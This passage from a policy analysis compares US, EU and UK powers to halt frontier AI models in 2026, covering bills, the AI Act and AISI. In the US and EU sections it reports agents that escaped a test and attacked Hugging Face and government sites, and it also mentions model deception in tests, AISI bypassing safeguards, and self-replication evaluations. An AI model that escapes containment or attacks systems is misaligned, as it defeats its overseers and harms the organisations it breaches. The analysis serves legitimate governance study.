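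A customer with employees in Canada sued. On 26 June Commerce exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The withdrawal removed the most pressing reason for a court to decide whether the letter was lawful.

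This was a binding measure, on the fifth rung of the ladder. It shows that the American government can restrict a frontier model within hours, but also that it was badly prepared to do so. The letter gave Anthropic no details of the danger. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told members of Congress that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks, but when they asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to a testing centre elsewhere in the department. The order did not restrict training, and it applied only to Anthropic, although other companies had models with comparable abilities.

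It probably made other companies see the government's voluntary requests as harder to refuse. On the day of the partial exemption, another developer released its new models only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to. The developer had just seen a competitor lose its best products overnight, so it had good reason to agree.

### Escaped agents and the September accord

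In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Nobody had told them to. Members of both parties cited the attack when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. Companies disclosed more incidents in September, including some in which agents had got into government websites.

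These incidents were focusing events, and by Kingdon's account of policy windows the moment was promising, because people could see the problem and lawmakers already had proposals ready. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher then resigned in public with a warning about human extinction. It also reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, and that OpenAI made a similar pledge and paused the training of its most capable models. Companies rarely ask for a slower pace in their own business, and this removed an obstacle that regulators usually face.

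Trump dismissed the safety warnings as a "hoax" early in the month. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. Senators normally fast-track a bill by asking for unanimous consent, which a single objection defeats, so the blocked requests don't show how a majority would have voted.

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. It calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety and leaves room for later regulation, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Trump has encouraged "self-policing". The accord represents the same level of government action as the promises that companies made under Biden in 2023.

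In late September, Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models until a third party had approved its safeguards, according to Blaze Media's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026). The motion quotes OpenAI's statements about the risk to humanity, but most of the harms it lists are to individual users, such as advice to minors about hurting themselves. A judge could more easily order changes to the chatbot than a halt to training.

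### The bills in Congress

In 2026, members of Congress proposed measures at almost every level of the ladder. The table lists the main proposals that would let officials stop a model.

| Proposal | Who or what it covers | Power to stop a model | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Secretary suspends development, release or internal use | In House committees; one sponsor is rewriting it |
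| Anthropic's draft | Models that could cause 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Commerce asks a court for a freeze | A draft that the company is promoting |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cause certain catastrophic incidents | Homeland Security orders a shutdown | Not passed; Ted Lieu plans to press for it in the new Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538, S. 5493) | Systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations | Automatic pause, then approval by a new department | In committee in both chambers |

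The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released in early June. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists safety disclosures, incident reports, outside auditors and protection for whistleblowers among the draft's requirements. The draft would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Industry, civil society and labour groups opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Bullock, who had helped write the *Radical Optionality* strategy, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would override so many state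 laws.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill on 23 July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office explains how it would work. The bill would cover developers with more than $50 million in revenue that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They would have to publish a safety plan, pay for a yearly audit and report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" with access to unredacted records at any time. If this organization found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary.

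The Secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting 45 days, followed by a final order lasting 90 days, renewable only on fresh findings. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. These provisions cover most of the steps a halt requires, including deciding when work may resume, which officials most easily forget. They would also be the only way a federal official could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A Secretary who feared a catastrophe could no longer rely on a letter like the one from June, although she might still use export controls for other reasons.

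The fine for defying an order is up to $10 million per violation per day. The top tier starts at $5 billion in annual revenue, or $13.7 million a day, so the maximum fine would take most of the revenue of a company that size. A company with $50 billion in revenue would lose only about 7% per violation and might decide that a few weeks of training were worth the fine. The bill therefore also makes wilful violations a crime.

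A weaker part of the bill is the standard that auditors would apply. They would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a company expects a model to be worth $1 trillion to society, and the auditor sees a 1% chance that it will cause $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is

1% × $10 trillion = $100 billion,

so the model passes easily. Each developer would also choose its own auditor. The bill asks Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the auditors are independent of the industry, which suggests that its sponsors saw the danger of capture.

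Anthropic's draft uses nearly the same definition of catastrophe but leaves the decision to a judge. Report's *В США начали продвигать законопроект о блокировке ИИ* (2026), an Azerbaijani news agency's summary of a Politico story, says that the company had been promoting the draft in Congress since the summer. Independent experts registered with the Commerce Department would have to show that a model could cause the stated harm through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The department could then ask a court to freeze the project. Anthropic had reason to want a judge to decide after its experience in June, and a judge is a useful check on a vindictive official. But gathering proof and persuading a court could take longer than a training run, so a court-ordered freeze suits a planned release better than an emergency.

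In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. It too would override state AI laws.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans in advance and wait for approval before releasing a model. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. People who recklessly break some of its provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the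 industry, The Standard reports.

Its threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. At the chip speed assumed in the earlier training-run example, 100,000 chips would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations but only three to reach 10²⁵. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive people, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Developers have already reported deception by some of their models in tests, so a strict reading could cover products now on sale. The pause is clever, perhaps by accident, in making companies wait until the department has hired everyone it needs, since companies usually benefit from a regulator with too few staff.

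Even some safety advocates declined to support the ban. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach".

None of these bills had become law by early December. AP found no consensus about which ideas might make it into a final bill. The outgoing Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then lapses.

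### State laws and pre-emption

Some states already have binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. It also protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it gives officials no power to halt a model. An earlier, stronger bill by the same author, Scott Wiener, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act covers similar ground to SB 53 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, in 2026.

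Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state ones, has become the main dispute in the negotiations. Companies object that fifty sets of state rules would be expensive. Matt Schruers, who represents technology companies, told a panel in December that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, thinks states have stepped in because Congress hasn't acted. He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, but he objected to a three-year block on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports both views.

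The administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without waiting for Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes these attempts. In December 2025 Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy under which federal regulation would override some state AI laws. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state law. But states may back down before a court rules. Colorado replaced its AI law with a milder one after Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over it.

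The difficulty of passing anything in Congress has prevented a national AI safety law, but it has also protected state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules. Republicans later dropped a block on state AI laws from the annual defence bill (*Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*).

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. In November Trahan proposed "floor preemption", under which a state law would survive if it was stricter than the federal one. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. That would protect the states better but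 could lose the bill its Republican support.

### The midterm elections

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

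These results are weaker evidence of support for safety rules than they look. The pollsters asked about AI and data centres together, so a voter worried about her electricity bill counts the same as one worried about extinction. People who oppose a data centre often object to its noise, water use or effect on power prices. They would be satisfied if the company built it in another state, which would not make the models safer. Restrictions in enough places could slow AI development by limiting computing power, but they would also limit harmless uses and might push training to countries where American inspectors can't go.

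Politicians also find the local complaints easier to answer. On 9 November the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill on permits for building projects that includes protection against data centres raising electricity costs. No frontier safety bill has come close to such a vote.

In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, and AP reports overwhelming support for making human control of AI a government priority. Concerns about safety and data centres can overlap. William Lawrence, who won a House seat in Michigan, campaigned against local data centres and called for a pause in AI development. Wiener, who wrote California's law, won a seat too.

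The new Democratic majorities are too small to pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber. If everyone votes, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

Democrats also disagree about who in the House should be in charge of AI policy. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one because it would take work away from their committees. This dispute could delay a bill even if Democrats agree about AI. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to help draft laws and advise Congress quickly after an incident.

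### Money in politics

AI companies and investors spent heavily on the elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It planned to spend many millions on advertisements to keep Alex Bores, an author of New York's RAISE Act, out of Congress. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group supporting candidates who favour AI safeguards. Both figures predate most of the campaign, so the final totals are probably higher.

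Olson would have predicted such heavy spending by a few companies, but the industry's disagreements weaken its effect. In May, companies argued both for and against blocking unsafe models. Some business leaders outside the AI industry also want binding rules. One of their groups, the Leadership Now Project, called for mandatory incident reports and a government power to halt models that pose a catastrophic risk. In December, a new campaign group, Irreplaceable, began spending at least a million dollars to call for a halt to all frontier development.

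### What stopped stronger measures

The June letter is the best test of the competing explanations. The government faced lobbyists, a race with China and a slow Congress that month, but it still took two of the country's most capable models away from their users. The difference from May was that officials believed a particular model was dangerous. The test is imperfect, because the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic may have made officials more willing to believe this, and another company seems to have raised the alarm.

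Even so, the letter suggests that the executive branch did so little about loss of control mainly because it was not convinced of the risk. Officials took cyberattacks seriously enough to set up tests and, once, to use force. Trump never showed the same concern about AI escaping human control. He called the warnings a hoax after agents had already broken out of their test environments, and at the Shenzhen summit two months later he still mostly praised AI. If he had been convinced, he could have quickly restored Biden's reporting duty.

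Lobbying seems to have affected the terms of the June executive order, since Sacks got a voluntary framework when others wanted a mandatory one. But he was persuading a president who already disliked the idea. Trump gave rivalry with China as his reason in May, and he may well have meant it, though it is a poor reason for refusing audits and incident reports. Rivalry can also lead to binding rules, as long as they target China. In November the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions on chip exports to the defence bill.

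Veto points matter more for a lasting law, and from January the person least willing to accept one will probably be the president. That makes the effect of veto points hard to separate from the effect of politicians' opinions, because Trump would remove the veto if he changed his mind. Nat Purser, who lobbies for mandatory audits, is more hopeful than she was a year ago and sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". A modest bill with audits and incident reports might attract four Republican senators, but it would still need Trump's signature or dozens more Republicans willing to override him.

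## The European Union and the United Kingdom: binding law and technical expertise

To stop a dangerous model, a government needs the legal power to order a halt and people who can tell which models are dangerous. The European Union has had much of the legal power since August 2026 but has few people to test models. The United Kingdom has one of the world's leading public testing bodies, but that body needs the developer's permission to see an unreleased model. Comparing them shows what a government can do with only one of the two.

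### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is mainly a product-safety law. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, to regulate uses of AI such as sorting job applications. Legislators later added rules for general-purpose models. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace those rules with self-regulation, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral. Chatham House, a London think tank, says French and German lobbying succeeded in weakening the requirements.

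Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider has further duties, which Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) sets out. The provider must test the model, including with deliberate attempts to misuse it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from cyberattack. Publishing the weights doesn't exempt a developer from any of this.

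The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The total includes fine-tuning and other later stages, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by splitting up the training. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same classification to a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from its scientific panel.

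A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. If a developer with 100,000 chips, at the speed assumed in the earlier example, crossed the line and kept training for the full two weeks before giving notice, the run would have used

10²⁵ + (14 × 86,400 seconds × 100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

or nearly six times the threshold. But companies plan such runs months ahead and know roughly how much computing they will need, so an honest developer should give notice well before that.

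The Act's duties are very general, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to meet them. Independent experts drafted it, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. A company may ignore the code, as Meta did, but it must then show another way that it complies with the law. The code's chapter on safety and security covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Signatories write a safety framework, send the AI Office a report on each new model and, in most cases, have outsiders test the model.

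The code's main weakness is that each company decides how much risk is acceptable. The AI Office can object to a company's reasoning, but two developers could set different limits for the same danger and both follow the code.

### The Commission's powers and first requests

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion, equal to 150 days of the maximum daily fine for a single violation under the American FRONTIER Act.

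An order to keep a model off the European market would be on the fifth rung of the ladder, but it would not stop a company from training the model in Texas and using it there.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some asked leading developers about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. Others, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself.

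On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions about the agents that had escaped from tests and attacked other organisations. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), a Portuguese report, quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge. She said that both companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that Brussels lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. In those cases, the reporting duty can't give Brussels the missing information, because the companies don't have it either.

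The Act may not cover these incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, says legal experts disagree. The Act applies mainly to models already on the European market and exempts some research and testing before that stage, and the agents escaped during tests. Virkkunen maintains that the rules cover a model's whole life. If the narrower reading is right, the EU's law has much the same gap as China's rules on generative AI, which don't apply to models a company uses only internally.

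Virkkunen said in November that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations are possible. None of these accounts, the latest from 2 December, reports a fine, a restriction or an evaluation by the AI Office. Four months is a short time for a new regulator, but a developer can release another model in that time.

### The postponed duties

The Act's largest set of rules covers "high-risk" uses, including AI that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at university. These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an omnibus law amending several parts of the Act came into force on 27 July and delayed most of them until 2 December 2027. Rules for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028.

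European industry had spent more than a year asking for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, called for a two-year pause. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had written an influential report on Europe's weak growth, wanted to pause the high-risk rules, and France and Germany backed a one-year delay that November. Chatham House also mentions fear of an American backlash, and cites a report that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, to $175 million in 2025.

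Supporters of the delay had a reasonable case that the EU lost little by waiting for rules that people could apply. Companies were supposed to rely on detailed technical standards to show compliance, but the standards bodies were late. A firm that prepared for August 2026 would have had to guess what the standards would require, and might have had to redo the work. Several national governments had not appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. Large companies could afford lawyers to deal with the uncertainty, but small ones might have stopped selling their products.

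Civil-society groups answered that people would go without protection in the meantime, and that companies that had prepared on time would not benefit. The deadline may also be postponed again.

The omnibus law is weak evidence about how the EU responds to catastrophic risk, because it left the duties for systemic-risk models on schedule. The company heads had asked the Commission to pause those duties too, and it refused. Lobbying delayed the rules that would have affected thousands of European firms, but not those aimed mostly at a few large American developers. The difference may reflect which companies European politicians want to protect as much as which dangers they fear.

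### The AI Security Institute

In 2023 the British government committed £100 million over two years to a team to study frontier models. The team became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Prime Minister Rishi Sunak held a summit at Bletchley Park, and was renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of AISI's American counterpart at about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's, which would make AISI's about $80 million. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), AI minister Narayan says AISI has more than a hundred technical experts.

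*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and attracting specialists who could earn more in industry. Safety institutes in several other countries use its testing software.

In December 2025 AISI reported that its testers had bypassed the safeguards of every model they had examined. The safeguards were improving, though. The testers needed about ten minutes to get one model to help with biological misuse, but more than seven hours for a model released six months later. Models were also becoming more capable. The best models' success rate on tests of the skills needed to copy themselves to other computers had risen from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These tests measured separate skills in a controlled setting, so they don't show that a model could escape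 and keep running in the real world.

AISI can test models that anyone can download, as it did with Kimi K3, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. Leading companies promised this access at Bletchley Park. Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that by 2024 a parliamentary committee had found that some developers were not providing it.

The White House has also been an obstacle. In September 2026 it asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished reviewing them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that Britain got its access back after 17 days. AISI has since resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*.

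A British law might not have prevented this. If the American government had forbidden the companies to share their models, a British demand for access would have forced them to disobey one government, and most would probably have obeyed the American one.

### Britain's missing bill

Sunak argued in 2023 that the government should not rush to regulate something it didn't yet understand, and should build expertise first. Labour won the 2024 election promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but ministers then repeatedly postponed the bill. The government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill, and a week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

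Ministers' preferences explain the delay better than veto points do. Labour won 411 of the 650 seats in the House of Commons, and a British government with such a majority can usually pass what it wants. Chatham House thinks the government put American investment first and wanted business rules closer to those of the United States. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) describes a government that could not agree on how far the rules should go or which risks they should address. A bitter dispute over whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted work also made any AI bill harder to draft.

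Britain also depends on models that foreign companies control. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) worries that regulation will cut the country off from these models. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. These figures weaken her case a little, because Britain had no frontier law that could have caused its 7%, and the EU's figure is only four percentage points higher.

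On 12 October Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, responded that his plans contained no new power, timetable or duty on developers, as Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*.

A week later the government proposed an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules that protect essential services from cyberattack. Two opinion pieces describe the new clause differently. Smith thinks it would give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, order tests and punish those that refuse. Miller, in *Cyber security*, describes a power to gather information after someone loses control of an AI agent, and says that reports of near misses would be voluntary. He adds that when an MP asked for an example of what the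 clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* is closer to Miller's account. It presents the aim as understanding incidents and preventing repeats, and says that secondary legislation and consultation will follow. The clause could become Britain's first binding measure on frontier developers, but the bill had not passed by early December.

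On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's protection, including the lack of any power to demand access to models, require incident reports or stop a release. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* explains that a new regulator, separate from AISI, would be able to pause high-risk training and prohibit a model's release. Seven of the committee's eleven members belong to the governing party, so the government can't easily dismiss the proposals as opposition politics.

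Keeping the regulator separate from AISI makes sense, because a company's engineers may speak less freely to testers who could fine their employer. But the regulator would need enough specialists to understand AISI's findings, or it would have to accept whatever the institute or the company told it.

### What each can order and judge

The table compares what the EU and the UK could do about a dangerous model in early December 2026.

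| Task | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Find out about a large training run | Provider must give notice | Depends on what companies share |
| Examine a model before release | Can demand information; the scope is disputed | With the developer's consent |
| Judge whether it is dangerous | Outside experts and a small, largely untested staff | Over a hundred specialists with three years' practice |
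| Learn about serious incidents | Mandatory reports | Mostly voluntary reports |
| Keep it off the market | Yes | No power designed for this |
| Stop the training | Doubtful | No |

In 2025 the AI Office had more than 125 staff, but many were lawyers, economists and policy officials, and only some worked on the safety of frontier models. Chatham House says the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the Act, so money may be less of a problem than finding people. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, according to Mätzler, and the Act allows it to use independent experts for evaluations. Arab 48 reports that the scientific panel has 60 members.

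The Commission would need strong evidence to withdraw a model. The developer would have hundreds of engineers to dispute the tests, and could challenge the decision in the EU's courts. If the AI Office can't test the model well itself, it may end up repeating the company's assessment. The Office has not published an evaluation, so nobody can say yet how well it would do.

AISI has technical expertise but no binding powers. If it found that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon, it could tell the developer, warn ministers or publish its findings, but the developer could still release the model. Companies have usually had good reasons to fix what AISI finds, since the advice is free and bad publicity would hurt their business. But AISI needs their permission to test future models, which gives it a reason to be tactful about problems it finds in current ones.

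In his speech, Narayan used the history of factory regulation to argue for building expert institutions. He said that Britain's early laws against child labour in factories achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them, and that Parliament created a factory inspectorate with four inspectors in 1833. But those inspectors also had a legal right to enter the mills, and AISI's experts have no such right to enter laboratories.

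Britain could probably pass a binding law faster than the EU could build technical expertise. A government with a large majority can pass a law within months, while AISI took three years to build its staff and methods. The British law would be weaker than the EU's, however, because losing access to the British market would hurt a company much less than losing access to the European one. The two could also work together. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and the AI Office could ask AISI to test a model that the Commission was considering restricting.

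### Conviction in Brussels and London

The EU regulated frontier AI without being clearly convinced that it could cause a catastrophe. The AI Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention models that might copy themselves or escape human control. But the law as a whole is about consumer safety and fundamental rights, and its heaviest fines are not for systemic risk. A company that sells an app for making fake nude pictures of real people can be fined up to 7% of its turnover under a ban that began on 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A developer that neglects its duties on loss of control can be fined at most 3%.

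Virkkunen's remarks fit this broader aim. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, a Swiss report in German, quotes her as saying that companies' warnings about human extinction could be part of their marketing. She thought the present risks were mainly in cybersecurity, though she also worried that future models might help terrorists make biological weapons. She said that companies that call their own systems very dangerous shouldn't put them on the market. That is a good rule for a product, but it doesn't deal with a model that escapes before anyone sells it.

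Britain has twice come closer to being convinced of AI risk. Sunak's government worried enough about extinction that a House of Lords committee called its "apocalyptic concerns" exaggerated in early 2024, according to IT Pro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. Those concerns mostly disappeared from ministers' speeches after the change of government. When Burnham took office in July 2026, AI seemed "largely peripheral" to him, according to the Financial Times, as quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*.

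Burnham seems to have changed his mind because of a letter from AISI and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in late November, which he said AI tools had enabled. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AISI believed, but was not certain, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. Other official bodies had issued warnings. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Security Centre had said Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

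10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and cited £500 million in the recent Budget for testing frontier models and for cyber defences. He wants the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 summit in Miami.

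The announcement includes a request for AI companies to be transparent and cooperate with AISI, but no proposal for a frontier AI bill. This is some support for the view that conviction is not enough, but Burnham's concern was only days old, too new to tell whether it is a settled belief, let alone whether it will lead to a law. The next session of Parliament will be a better test. His party has the votes to pass the bill the committee wants, and AISI could supply much of the technical advice, so if the government leaves the bill out again, it will be hard to blame Parliament or a lack of expertise.
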